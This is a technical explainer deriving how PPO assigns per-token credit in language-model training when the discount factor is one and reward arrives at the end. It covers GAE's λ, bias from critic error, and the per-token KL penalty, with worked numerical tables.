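# Per-token credit in language-model PPO when the discount factor is one and the reward comes at the end

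## How PPO treats a written response as a series of decisions

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm. It trains a program that acts and receives numerical rewards, making the actions that led to high reward more likely. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) presented PPO as a general method and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Developers of language models later used it, first to fit chatbots to human preferences and then to train models on mathematics and coding problems, where a program can check the answer.

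A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but it usually receives a reward only once, after the last token. For a mathematics problem, a checker compares the final answer with the correct one. For open-ended chat, a reward model, which is a second network trained beforehand on people's choices between responses, scores the whole reply. A response of three thousand tokens therefore receives a single number, from which the training program has to derive a separate adjustment for each token. Researchers call this difficulty the credit assignment problem, and Schulman, Moritz and colleagues attribute it to the long delay between an action and its effect on reward (*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, 2015).

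### States, actions and the end of the episode

Reinforcement learning describes a task in terms of states and actions. In text generation, the state s_t is the prompt followed by every token written so far, and the action y_t is the next token. The policy, the rule that picks actions, is the language model. In each state, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability π(y_t | s_t), and a sampler draws the next token from these probabilities. Appending that token to the state gives the next state.

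Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, model this as a decision process of indefinite length. When the sampler draws the end-of-sequence token, the process enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves and which gives no reward. In practice, developers also cap the length so every response ends. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, give a response that reaches the cap unfinished a large negative score, such as −10.

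One complete response is an episode. When the model works as an agent, alternating between writing commands and reading their output, the episode is the whole run, which can be very long. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, trained agents on terminal tasks with up to 64 turns and a context of 65,536 tokens.

Writing differs from steering a robot in one convenient respect. Nothing random happens between choosing a token and arriving at the next state, because the next state is just the old text with the token attached. Within a single response, then, all remaining uncertainty about the score comes from tokens that the model has yet to draw. (An agent's surroundings can add randomness of their own between turns.)

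The task score R is the terminal reward, given at the last token, and the task reward at every earlier token is zero. *VinePPO* (2024), a paper on credit assignment in language models, uses the same setup as Han and Hu. Training maximises the expected sum of rewards over the episode. Reinforcement learning often reduces later rewards in that sum by multiplying each one by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. *Back to Basics* (2024) notes in its account of PPO that the usual choice for language models is γ = 1. At that setting, R counts in full for every token, however far the token is from the end.

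### From one score to many adjustments

PPO belongs to the policy-gradient methods, which change the model's parameters θ in the direction

ĝ = average over sampled tokens of A_t · ∇ log π_θ(y_t | s_t)

The gradient term is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the sampled token more likely in that state. A_t scales the size of the change, and its sign determines whether the token's probability rises or falls.

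Several choices of A_t give the right gradient on average. The crudest is the total reward of the episode. With R = 1 for a correct answer, the update then pushes up every token in a correct response, the pointless ones included, and only over a great many samples do the pushes on pointless tokens cancel out. A much less noisy weight is the advantage, defined as the difference between two expectations:

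A(s_t, y_t) = Q(s_t, y_t) − V(s_t)

Here V(s_t) is the average reward still to come if the current policy continues from s_t, and Q(s_t, y_t) is the same average given that the next token is y_t. The advantage measures how much better that token is than the policy's average choice at that point. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues point out that an update weighted by the advantage favours a token exactly when its advantage is positive, and that its variance is close to the lowest possible.

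In text generation, the current state and the chosen token fully determine the next state, so a token's true advantage at γ = 1 equals its own reward plus the change it causes in expected future reward. If a token raises the model's chance of a correct answer from 75 to 95 per cent, its advantage is 0.20, counting only the task score.

Nobody knows those true expectations, so PPO trains a second predictor, the critic, to estimate V(s_t). NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*, the guide to one current training library, describes the critic as a language model with a scalar value head: an output layer that produces one number at each position instead of a probability for each word in the vocabulary. The critic can be a separate network or a value head attached to the policy. Its training is ordinary regression. For each token of a finished response the program computes the return-to-go,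 the sum of all rewards from that token to the end of the episode,

G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T

and adjusts the critic to shrink the squared error (V(s_t) − G_t)². The pseudocode in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) has this undiscounted sum as its target; other implementations use a target that mixes in the critic's own earlier predictions. A single return-to-go is partly luck, since the same opening might have led to a different ending. The prediction that minimises squared error over many such samples is their average, which is what V(s_t) means.

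The critic differs from the reward model, which scores finished responses and stays fixed during training. The critic gives a value at every position of an unfinished text, in one pass over the sequence. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the critic needs refitting after every batch because it has to predict the returns of the current policy, which keeps changing.

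PPO is called "proximal" because it limits each update. The algorithm generates a batch of responses and usually makes several updates from it. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues found that unrestrained reuse often led to destructively large changes. PPO therefore uses the ratio ρ_t between the token's probability under the policy in training and its probability under the old policy that sampled it, and maximises the average of min(ρ_t·A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A_t). The sign of the advantage A_t determines whether the update favours raising or lowering the token's probability, and clipping limits the gain from doing so. With ε = 0.2, a token with positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20 per cent, and a token with negative advantage brings none once its probability has fallen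 by 20 per cent. The objective still penalises movement in the wrong direction in full. On seven simulated-robot tasks, this version reached an average score of 0.82, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 the best result, against −0.39 with no limit.

Developers commonly discard the critic after training, because a deployed model writes with the policy alone. In an exception to this practice, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, used the critic to guide a search over possible continuations, which raised the success rate on a sentiment-control task by about 30 percentage points. Many developers now train without a critic too, using methods such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to one prompt and gives every token of a response the same advantage, computed from how the response's score compares with the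 group's average. According to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers largely abandoned critics after the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with GRPO, but strong results from newer critic-based methods have since revived interest in them.

### The reward at each token

The terminal reward is rarely the only one in the standard recipe. Optimising hard against a score can ruin a model's writing, so developers also charge the policy for drifting from a reference policy, a frozen model that is usually the starting point of training. The charge depends on the log-ratio, the log of the current policy's probability for the sampled token divided by the reference policy's:

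log-ratio_t = log [π(y_t | s_t) / π_ref(y_t | s_t)]

Liu and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues both write the resulting reward in the same form:

r_t = −β · log-ratio_t, at every token before the last

r_T = −β · log-ratio_T + R, at the last token

The first term is the per-token KL penalty. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, because the sum of the log-ratios over a response equals this divergence on average.

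PPO therefore involves two frozen copies of the model, and they do different work. The old policy is the one that wrote the current batch, and a new copy replaces it at the next batch; clipping compares against it. The reference policy normally stays the same throughout, and the KL penalty compares against that. (The appendix by Ivison and colleagues prints the reference policy in the clipping ratio too, where the original PPO paper has the old policy.)

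Three settings in this recipe affect how credit is assigned to tokens. The discount factor γ sets how much value a reward loses per token of delay. The penalty strength β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the reference policy. The third setting, λ, belongs to generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the usual method of computing A_t, and controls how much the estimate relies on the critic's later predictions instead of observed rewards. At λ = 1, the advantage is the return-to-go minus the critic's prediction. At λ = 0, it depends only on the token's own reward and the critic's predictions just before and just after the token.

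### A five-token example

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 + 25?" and the model replies "The answer is 42", followed by the end-of-sequence token. The checker gives R = 1. The probabilities and the critic's predictions below are invented. The example uses β = 0.05, the main setting of Ivison and colleagues, and γ = 1.

| Token | Probability, policy | Probability, reference | Log-ratio | KL penalty term | Task reward | Total reward r_t | Return-to-go G_t | Critic's prediction V(s_t) |
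|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.182 | −0.009 | 0 | −0.009 | 0.939 | 0.72 |
| answer | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.948 | 0.72 |
| is | 0.76 | 0.80 | −0.051 | +0.003 | 0 | +0.003 | 0.948 | 0.74 |
| 42 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.693 | −0.035 | 0 | −0.035 | 0.945 | 0.75 |
| (end) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.405 | −0.020 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.95 |

The critic makes each prediction before the model draws the token in that row. The program sets the value after the end token to zero because no reward remains. The policy gives "is" less probability than the reference does, so the penalty for that token becomes a tiny bonus.

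In the implementation that Lambert walks through in *Lecture 4* of his course on training language models from human feedback, the program stores three numbers per token when it generates the batch: the log-probability under the old policy, the log-probability under the reference policy, and the critic's prediction. It then holds them fixed while it updates the policy. Only the task score is a single number for the whole response, and the program has to place it at the last generated token. Lambert counts placing it at the end of the padded row, after the response has finished, among the common silent bugs, in which training runs but the model learns the wrong thing.

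The return-to-go column is nearly constant. "The" comes four tokens before the reward and has almost the same return as "42", even though "42" is the token that answers the question. Observed reward alone therefore credits every token in the response about equally. The critic's column does distinguish between tokens, rising from 0.75 to 0.95 across "42", but its values are a network's estimates, and how much the model can learn from them depends on their accuracy.

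### The objective and the estimator

How does an early token get credit when γ = 1 and the only task reward comes at the end? Does anything in the recipe favour near rewards over far ones? To answer these questions, we need to distinguish what training maximises from how the program estimates each token's contribution to it.

The horizon of the objective is how far ahead rewards count in the quantity that training maximises. With γ = 1, it extends to the end of the episode. The reach of the estimator is how many tokens back an observed reward carries appreciable weight without passing through the critic. It depends on λ as well as γ, and it can be far shorter than the horizon. If a response has 5,000 tokens and the estimator reaches back 100, the final score still counts as much in the objective from the first token as from the last, but the first token's advantage contains almost none of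 the observed score. The outcome can affect that advantage only through the critic, which must have learned from other episodes which openings tend to end well. The update is still correct on average if the critic is accurate, but the first token gets the wrong credit if the critic is wrong about openings.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues make a similar distinction, writing that γ and λ "serve different purposes". Setting λ below 1 biases the gradient only when the critic is inaccurate, whereas setting γ below 1 biases it even with a perfect critic. They take the undiscounted sum of rewards as the true objective and treat γ as another way to reduce noise in the estimate, while other accounts include the discount in the objective itself. At γ = 1 the two interpretations are equivalent, and any preference for earlier rewards must come from something other than the discount.

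The KL penalty is part of the objective because its small rewards enter the sum that training maximises. Changing β therefore changes which policy is best, even for a program that computes every advantage exactly.

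## Derivation: what a discount of one and a λ below one do to each token's credit

If β = 0, there is no KL penalty and the task score R is the only reward. With γ = 1, the return-to-go is then R at every position, so any difference in credit between two tokens of the same response must come from the critic or from λ.

Because the critic can be wrong, the derivation distinguishes V(s_t), the critic's value prediction, from V^π(s_t), the true expected score under the current policy π. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the score is 1 or 0, V^π(s_t) is the probability that the policy goes on to finish correctly.

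### From residuals to advantages

GAE starts from the temporal-difference (TD) residual, which compares two neighbouring predictions:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

With γ = 1 and a terminal reward, this becomes

δ_t = V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t), at every token before the last

δ_T = R − V(s_T), at the last token

For every token before the last, the residual is the change in the critic's prediction across that token. If the critic is exact, this change is the token's true advantage.

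When we add k consecutive residuals starting at token t, the predictions in between cancel, and this telescoping sum leaves V(s_{t+k}) − V(s_t). A sum that runs to the last token leaves R − V(s_t), which contains no later predictions.

Each of these sums is an estimate of the same advantage, and GAE averages them. In the finite version that Wei and colleagues write out, the sum of k residuals has weight (1−λ)λ^(k−1), and the sum that runs to the end takes the remaining weight, λ^(T−t). A residual l steps ahead belongs to every sum longer than l, and the weights of those sums add up to λ^l. The average therefore reduces to

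Â_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + … + λ^(T−t)δ_T

A program can compute this in one backward pass over the response, because Â_t = δ_t + λÂ_{t+1}.

At λ = 1 the whole sum telescopes to R − V(s_t). At λ = 0 only the first residual survives, and the observed score enters the last token's advantage alone. For values in between, it helps to collect the terms by prediction:

Â_t = −V(s_t) + (1−λ)[V(s_{t+1}) + λV(s_{t+2}) + … + λ^(T−t−1)V(s_T)] + λ^(T−t)R

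The observed score has weight λ^(T−t). The critic's later predictions share the rest, 1 − λ^(T−t).

### How fast the observed score fades

A token k steps before the end receives the final residual with weight λ^k. The table gives that weight for three values of λ.

| λ | Weight halves every | 100 tokens back | 200 tokens back | 1,000 tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13.5 tokens | 0.006 | 0.000035 | 5 × 10⁻²³ |
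| 0.99 | 69 tokens | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 693 tokens | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

At λ = 0.95, only the last 90 tokens of a 3,000-token response receive at least one per cent of the final residual. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) describes 0.95 as the usual default and traces it to simulated robots and Atari games. Rewards in those tasks arrive throughout the episode, so an estimator that covers only a few dozen steps still includes many of them. In a long mathematical solution, the only reward comes at the end, too far from most tokens to fall within that range.

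One remedy ties λ to the response length L. Wei and colleagues use the rule λ = 1 − 1/(αL), taken from *VAPO* (2025), a training recipe for long reasoning. With α = 0.5, λ is 0.98 for a response of 100 tokens and 0.9996 for one of 5,000. In both cases the final residual has a weight of 0.135 in the first token's credit, close to e^(−1/α), the limit for long responses. The choice of α therefore sets the smallest weight that the observed score can have, whatever the length. That minimum is about 0.51 at α = 1.5 and about 0.000045 at α = 0.1, where credit for the opening tokens depends almost entirely on the critic.

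In *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026) measure distance in segments rather than tokens. They start a new segment wherever the model samples a token to which it gave a low probability (below 0.2 in their main runs), on the theory that such tokens begin a new step of reasoning. The weight is multiplied by λ at each boundary and stays constant in between. With λ = 0.95 and a boundary every 50 tokens, a token 3,000 tokens from the end would receive the final residual with weight 0.95^60, or about 0.046. Under ordinary GAE with the same λ, the weight would be practically zero.

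### A four-token response

Suppose a response has four tokens, and the critic's predictions just before them are 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, in order. Suppose also that the answer is correct, so R = 1.

| Token | Prediction V(s_t) | Residual δ_t | Advantage, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.466 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.490 | 0.4 |
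| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.1 |

If the critic is exact, the λ = 0 column shows how much each token changed the chance of success. Token 1 made no difference, and token 2 raised it by 0.4. At λ = 1, both tokens receive a credit of 0.5.

The error in token 1's credit averages out over many responses. After token 1, half of all continuations succeed, giving it a credit of 0.5, and half fail, giving it 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so its average credit is zero. After token 2, nine continuations in ten succeed, so its average credit is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.4. Setting λ to 1 therefore gives the right credit on average but a noisy one in any single response, while setting λ to 0 with an exact critic gives the right credit every time.

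With a terminal score of 0 or 1, the standard deviation of R − V^π(s_t) is at most 0.5, however long the response, whereas the noise in a robot's return can grow as rewards accumulate. The variance of the gradient can still grow with length because the gradient sums over many tokens, and Wei and colleagues derive an upper bound proportional to length. Lowering λ reduces the noise in each token's advantage further. If the critic is exact and the uncertainty about a problem the model solves half the time resolves evenly over 1,000 tokens, lowering λ from 1 to 0.95 cuts the noise in the first token's advantage from 0.5 to about 0.05.

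Wang and colleagues focus on the difference in advantage between adjacent tokens. At λ = 1, the two advantages differ by exactly the change in the critic's prediction between the tokens; here, tokens 2 and 3 differ by 0.4. If the prediction moves in the wrong direction, the advantages of the two tokens in that response are in the wrong order. At λ = 1, such errors add noise to the policy gradient but don't change its average, because the critic's prediction acts only as a baseline. With λ below 1, errors in the predicted changes can also bias the average.

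Now suppose the critic has learned nothing and predicts 0.5 at every position. The first three residuals are zero and the last is 0.5. At λ = 0.95 the four advantages are 0.43, 0.45, 0.475 and 0.5, and at λ = 0 they are 0, 0, 0 and 0.5. In general, a critic that predicts the same number v everywhere gives

Â_t = λ^(T−t)(R − v)

With such a critic, λ acts like a discount. The average update is the same as in a run with γ = λ and a score of R − v. The opening tokens therefore get more credit if a correct answer comes sooner and a smaller penalty if a wrong answer comes later, even though the objective has no discount.

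### What γ below 1 changes

With a true discount, that preference remains even when the critic is perfect. Wang and colleagues write the return-to-go for a terminal reward as γ^(T−t)R, and an exact critic would predict its expectation. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer 500 tokens away is worth 0.61, and one 1,000 tokens away is worth 0.37. The critic's target therefore depends on the number of tokens remaining as well as the probability of success.

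A discount factor below one can reverse the ranking of two methods. For example, a quick method may solve 60 per cent of problems in 200 tokens, while a careful method solves 90 per cent in 1,000. Without a discount, the careful method has the higher expected reward, 0.9 against 0.6. At γ = 0.999, the quick method's expected reward is about 0.49 and the careful method's is about 0.33.

Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, give the usual reason for γ = 1, which is to avoid penalising long completions relative to short ones. That reason holds when rewards are positive. Discounting also shrinks negative rewards, so it penalises long failures less than short ones. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, score a wrong answer at −1. At γ = 0.999, that penalty would shrink to −0.37 when it is 1,000 tokens away, and a policy that could not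 solve the problem would get a higher return by continuing to write.

The gradient formula in Schulman et al.'s GAE paper applies the discount from each token's own position, not from the start of the response, so a reward at the end is discounted most for the opening tokens and hardly at all for the last ones. A discount factor below one therefore most reduces the credit for early decisions about how to approach a problem, such as committing to a long solution.

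### The critic as reward shaping

Why does λ below 1 not do the same harm when the critic is good? Schulman and colleagues answer with an idea from earlier work, reward shaping. Choose any function Φ of the state, and replace each reward r_t with

r_t + γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)

The added terms telescope over an episode, so shaping changes the discounted return from s_t by −Φ(s_t). This amount doesn't depend on which token the policy picks at s_t, so shaping changes when rewards arrive but leaves every true advantage unchanged.

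If Φ is the critic's prediction V, the shaped reward is the TD residual, and GAE is the sum of shaped rewards discounted by γλ instead of γ. In a language model with γ = 1, GAE uses the critic to spread the final score over the tokens, then discounts the shaped rewards by λ per token. Shaped rewards much further ahead than 1/(1−λ) tokens, which is 20 tokens at λ = 0.95, therefore contribute little to a token's credit.

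Whether this loses anything depends on where the consequences of a token show up. Schulman and colleagues measure this with a response function:

χ(l) = E[r_{t+l} | s_t, y_t] − E[r_{t+l} | s_t]

Here E stands for an average over the policy's continuations. The function χ gives the change in the expected reward l steps later once we know which token the policy chose, and at γ = 1 its values add up to the advantage. It can be used to judge when discounting is safe, since the error is small if an action's effect on rewards dies away within about 1/(1−γ) steps. For a response of fixed length with a terminal reward, the effect never dies away, because χ is zero at every step until the last, where it equals the whole advantage. This is the worst case for any method that cuts off distant rewards.

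Shaping with an exact critic moves that whole effect to the token itself. V^π(s_t) is by definition the average of V^π(s_{t+1}) over the tokens that the policy might choose, so every later residual has an average of zero, whatever happened before it. Given s_t and y_t, then,

E[Â_t] = E[δ_t] + λ·0 + λ²·0 + … = the true advantage

for any λ between 0 and 1. The steeper discount removes only noise. Suppose the tenth token of a 5,000-token solution picks a method that raises the chance of success from 50 to 70 per cent. An exact critic's prediction rises by 0.2 across that token, and the token gets its credit at once, with no need for the score to travel back 4,990 steps.

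The critic has to learn such predictions from earlier responses. When its training target is R at every position, each response's outcome directly changes the critic's prediction for every prefix of that response.

Training the critic with a λ below 1 weakens that direct link. Its target is then Â_t + V(s_t), and at λ = 0.95 the target for a token 200 steps from the end contains only 0.000035 of the observed score. The rest comes from the critic's own older predictions, so information about the outcome reaches early tokens gradually, over successive batches. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) add in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that a critic can fit such a target closely and still predict the real outcome badly, because the target contains the critic's own earlier output. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose separate values of λ, 1.0 for the critic's target and about 0.95 for the policy's advantages.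 They call this decoupled GAE, and *VAPO* adopts it.

### Whether an arbitrary critic adds bias

To justify the separation, Yuan and colleagues make the stronger claim, in their Equation 8, that putting an arbitrary value function into GAE "does not introduce additional bias" to the policy gradient, for any λ. If that were so, a poor critic would add only noise to training, and a short reach would be safe with any critic.

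Their argument starts by writing GAE as a weighted average of partial returns, minus V(s_t). It then drops V(s_t), which is sound. The policy draws its next token after reaching s_t, so V(s_t) scales the gradient term ∇ log π(y_t | s_t) by the same amount for every possible token. That term averages to zero over the policy's own choices because the probabilities always sum to one. A baseline that depends only on what came before the token therefore has no effect on the average update, however inaccurate it is.

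The partial returns remain, and for λ below 1 they contain the critic too. The prediction V(s_{t+1}) depends on which token the policy chose, so it is not a baseline and the cancellation does not apply to it. Schulman and colleagues state the general requirement that the part of the estimate following the action must equal, on average, the true expected return for that action. The complete observed return meets this requirement, but a return that stops early and substitutes V(s_{t+k}) for the rest generally does not unless the critic is exact.

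In an invented example, the policy is equally likely to write token a or token b. Its response is correct 80 per cent of the time after a and 40 per cent after b, so the true advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. The critic correctly predicts 0.6 before the choice, but then wrongly predicts 0.5 after a and 0.7 after b. Whichever token is chosen, the critic's prediction then stays the same until the end of the response.

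At λ = 1, the average advantages are +0.2 and −0.2, as they should be. If the critic had predicted 0.1 before the choice, both would be higher by 0.5 and the gap between them, which determines the average update, would be the same. At λ = 0, however, a receives −0.1 and b receives +0.1, so training makes the worse token more likely. For other settings, with the final token k steps after the choice, the average advantage of a is

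−0.1 + 0.3λ^k

and that of b is the same with the opposite sign. At λ = 0.95, the expression turns negative when k reaches 22. In any response that runs on for 22 tokens or more after the choice, the average update favours the wrong token. Sampling more responses does not help, since, as Wei and colleagues note, larger batches reduce variance and leave bias where it was.

The general formula follows from writing the critic's error as ε(s) = V(s) − V^π(s). Gong and colleagues carry out the algebra for their segmented estimator, and with segments of one token it gives the error of ordinary GAE:

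−ε(s_t) + (1−λ)[ε(s_{t+1}) + λε(s_{t+2}) + … + λ^(T−t−1)ε(s_T)]

The term −ε(s_t) is the baseline's error, and it does not affect the average gradient. The bracket contains the errors at prefixes that follow the chosen token. It is zero if λ = 1 or if the critic is exact at all of those prefixes. *SeeUPO* (2026) bounds the same error and shows its dependence on the action explicitly, since the later errors in the bound are averages conditional on both s_t and the action. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* directly contradicts the claim of Yuan and colleagues, stating that with λ below 1, approximation error biases the advantage unless the critic is right at every state the policy visits. In *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026), the critic's error also biases the policy update, by an amount that depends on λ.

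A biased advantage does not bias the gradient if the bracket has the same average whichever token the policy chose, because the bracket then acts as a baseline. Even a constant critic error can fail this condition. If the critic is too high by the same amount c at every position, the terms of the formula add up to −cλ^(T−t), which is close to zero far from the end and equals −c at the last token. The policy decides when to stop, so the choice to end the response receives the full −c, while the choice to continue receives a smaller shift. With λ below 1, a critic that is uniformly too high therefore discourages stopping, and one that is uniformly too low encourages it. At λ = 1, every token receives the same shift, which has no average effect on the gradient.

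Raising λ a little may reduce the bias less than expected. In their paper on GAE, Schulman and colleagues observe that the bias of a partial return generally shrinks as the return grows longer, because the prediction at its end is discounted more heavily. At γ = 1 there is no such discount. For a token 1,000 steps from the end, the critic's later predictions carry practically all the weight at λ = 0.95 and still carry 99.996 per cent of it at λ = 0.99. The higher λ shifts that weight to predictions further ahead, on average about 100 tokens away instead of 20. This helps if the critic is more accurate closer to the end. Gong and colleagues assume in their theorem that the limit on the critic's error grows exponentially with distance from the end, but this assumption describes a typical critic and need not hold for a given one.

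Even at λ = 1, the critic cannot be entirely arbitrary, because the baseline cancels only if the critic's prediction does not depend on the chosen token or anything after it. Schulman and colleagues warn against updating the critic before computing the advantages, and give the extreme case of a critic that has overfitted the batch. With a terminal reward, such a critic would predict R at every prefix of each response, so every residual would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. Implementations avoid this by storing the predictions before any update on the batch.

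Decoupled GAE, which uses one λ for the critic and another for the policy, can be justified without the claim that Yuan and colleagues make for it. Using two values of λ creates no bias by itself, because an exact critic gives the right average advantage at any λ, however it was trained. Setting the critic's λ to 1 helps because it makes the critic's target an unbiased sample of V^π(s_t) at every position, which removes one source of the errors in the bracket. Any remaining errors still bias the policy's update when the policy's λ is below 1.

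## Derivation: what the per-token KL penalty adds to each token's credit

When β is above zero, every token carries a reward of its own, and the return-to-go is no longer R at every position. At γ = 1 it becomes

G_t = R − β(log-ratio_t + log-ratio_{t+1} + … + log-ratio_T)

Each token's credit therefore includes the penalty on its own log-ratio and on every later one. Because the discount factor is one, a penalty 1,000 tokens later counts in full. The KL penalty is a dense reward, applied at every token, while the task score is sparse and arrives only at the end. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this arrangement as usual.

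### The sign and size of a charge

The log-ratio for a single token can be positive or negative. Suppose the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference gives each of them 0.5. The log-ratios are 0.470 and −0.916. At β = 0.05, the KL term subtracts 0.0235 from the reward for the more likely token and adds 0.0458 to the reward for the other. But the policy samples the more likely token four times as often, so the average log-ratio is 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916 = 0.193.

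That average is the KL divergence between the two distributions, which is defined as a sum over the whole vocabulary, weighted by the policy's probabilities. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) explains why a program can use the one sampled token instead. The policy draws the samples, so averaging over many of them applies the same weights.

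The average KL penalty over tokens sampled from the policy is never negative. Since log x is at most x − 1, the average of log(π_ref/π) is at most the average of π_ref/π minus one, which is zero. The penalty can slightly raise the reward on individual tokens, but on average it lowers the reward unless the policy matches the reference.

The per-token penalties in a response sum to β times the log of the ratio between the response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. This is because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and the log of a product is a sum of logs. In the earlier arithmetic example, the policy gives the reply "The answer is 42" a probability of 0.295 and the reference gives it 0.086. The log of their ratio is 1.23, so the total penalty at β = 0.05 is 0.061, which is why the first token's return-to-go was 0.939.

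*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) explains that the token-level divergences add up to the divergence over complete responses only if we measure them on partial responses sampled from the current policy. A token therefore affects the total penalty both through its own log-ratio and by affecting which partial responses the policy continues from.

### How an early token pays for later drift

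PPO treats each charge as a fixed number, although the charge depends on the policy in training. Patel remarks that such a reward looks odd. To check that it is harmless, write the objective as

J = average of [R − β · (sum of all log-ratios)]

A small change in the policy's parameters affects J by changing both the probability of each response and the KL penalty on it. The gradient of the penalty term in the reward is −β times the sum of ∇ log π(y_t | s_t) over the response's tokens. Each term in that sum averages to zero, for the same reason that a baseline does not bias the gradient, so the program can ignore the penalty's dependence on the parameters. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) carry out this calculation in *A Comedy of Estimators* and conclude that a log-ratio placed in the reward gives an unbiased gradient.

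The rest of the gradient comes from the change in how often the policy writes each response. The ordinary policy gradient accounts for this change by weighting every token by the response's total reward, including the KL penalties. The penalties on tokens before t are already fixed when the policy draws y_t, so they act as a baseline, and their contribution to token t's gradient also averages to zero. The remaining weight on token t is G_t, which is R minus β times the sum of the log-ratios from t onwards.

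*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same weight for a wider family of penalties. It stresses that a token's weight includes the penalties on later tokens but not those on earlier ones. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) points out that putting the penalty directly into the loss instead of the reward generally misses those later penalties.

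The total penalty on later tokens can be much larger than the token's own penalty. Suppose the policy and the reference both assign probability 0.5 to each of two opening words, so both words have a log-ratio of zero and no penalty of their own. The policy then writes 300 tokens, with an average log-ratio of 0.01 after the first word and 0.002 after the second. At β = 0.05, the later penalties total 0.15 and 0.03. If both openings are equally likely to end in a correct answer, the second word's average credit is 0.12 higher, so training favours it.

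The derivation is exact for the first update on a batch, when the policy being trained is still the one that generated the responses. Later updates reuse the stored log-ratios, which are by then slightly out of date.

### What the critic has to predict

Since the return-to-go now contains charges, the critic has to predict them. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, define the value of a state accordingly, as the expected sum of rewards minus β times the log-ratios still to come. With a terminal reward,

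V^π(s_t) = expected R − β · (expected sum of the remaining log-ratios)

With a score of 1 or 0, the KL penalty means that the value is no longer the probability of success. For example, if a policy solves a problem 75 per cent of the time and writes 1,000 tokens with an average log-ratio of 0.01, the expected penalty at β = 0.05 is 0.5, so the value at the start is 0.25. Halfway through, if the chance of success is still 75 per cent, half the penalty remains and the value is 0.5. An exact critic's prediction therefore rises by 0.25 over those 500 tokens, although the chance of success has not changed.

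This rise correctly adds nothing to the tokens' average credit. The KL penalty subtracts an average of 0.0005 per token and the prediction rises by 0.0005, so the average residual is zero. The cancellation depends on the critic's estimates of R, how many tokens are left, and how far they will drift from the reference model. A critic that predicts success perfectly but leaves out the penalties therefore gives the wrong value for the penalized objective, and its error is largest at the start of a long response.

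### Charging at every token or once at the end

The KL penalty could affect training through its presence in the objective or through its density, meaning that the program spreads it over the tokens. We can separate these effects by comparing this program with one that adds up the per-token penalties and subtracts the total from R at the last token. The second program has the same objective, but its reward is completely sparse.

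At γ = λ = 1, both programs have the same expected gradient. In the sparse version, the return-to-go of token t also includes the charges on tokens before t, but their contribution to the gradient averages to zero, as in the derivation above. The updates may be noisier, because each token's weight includes charges it didn't influence.

Applying the KL penalty at each token instead of all at the end is a form of reward shaping, so it leaves every true advantage unchanged. Let Φ(s_t) be −β times the sum of the log-ratios before token t, and let Φ be zero once the response has ended. Adding Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) to the sparse reward at every token gives exactly the usual reward with a per-token penalty. The two value functions differ at each state by Φ(s_t), the penalty accumulated so far. If each version uses an exact critic for its own rewards, the individual TD residuals are also the same,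 so GAE returns identical advantages at any λ.

The sparse version makes the critic's prediction harder. To predict the final total, the critic has to estimate the penalty the response has already accumulated, which depends on the probabilities that the reference model gave to every earlier token. With the penalty at each token, the program accounts for past penalties exactly and the critic only has to predict the future ones.

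Clipping and normalisation can disturb the equivalence between the dense and sparse versions. Suppose a token has an advantage of 0.1 in the dense version and earlier KL penalties add up to 0.3. If the critic fails to remove those penalties, the token's advantage in the sparse version is −0.2. At the first update nothing is clipped, so the difference still averages out. At later updates it no longer averages out exactly, because the change of sign makes clipping limit decreases in the token's probability instead of increases. Many programs also divide the advantages by their standard deviation across the batch. The noise from past penalties raises that standard deviation, which makes every advantage in the batch smaller.

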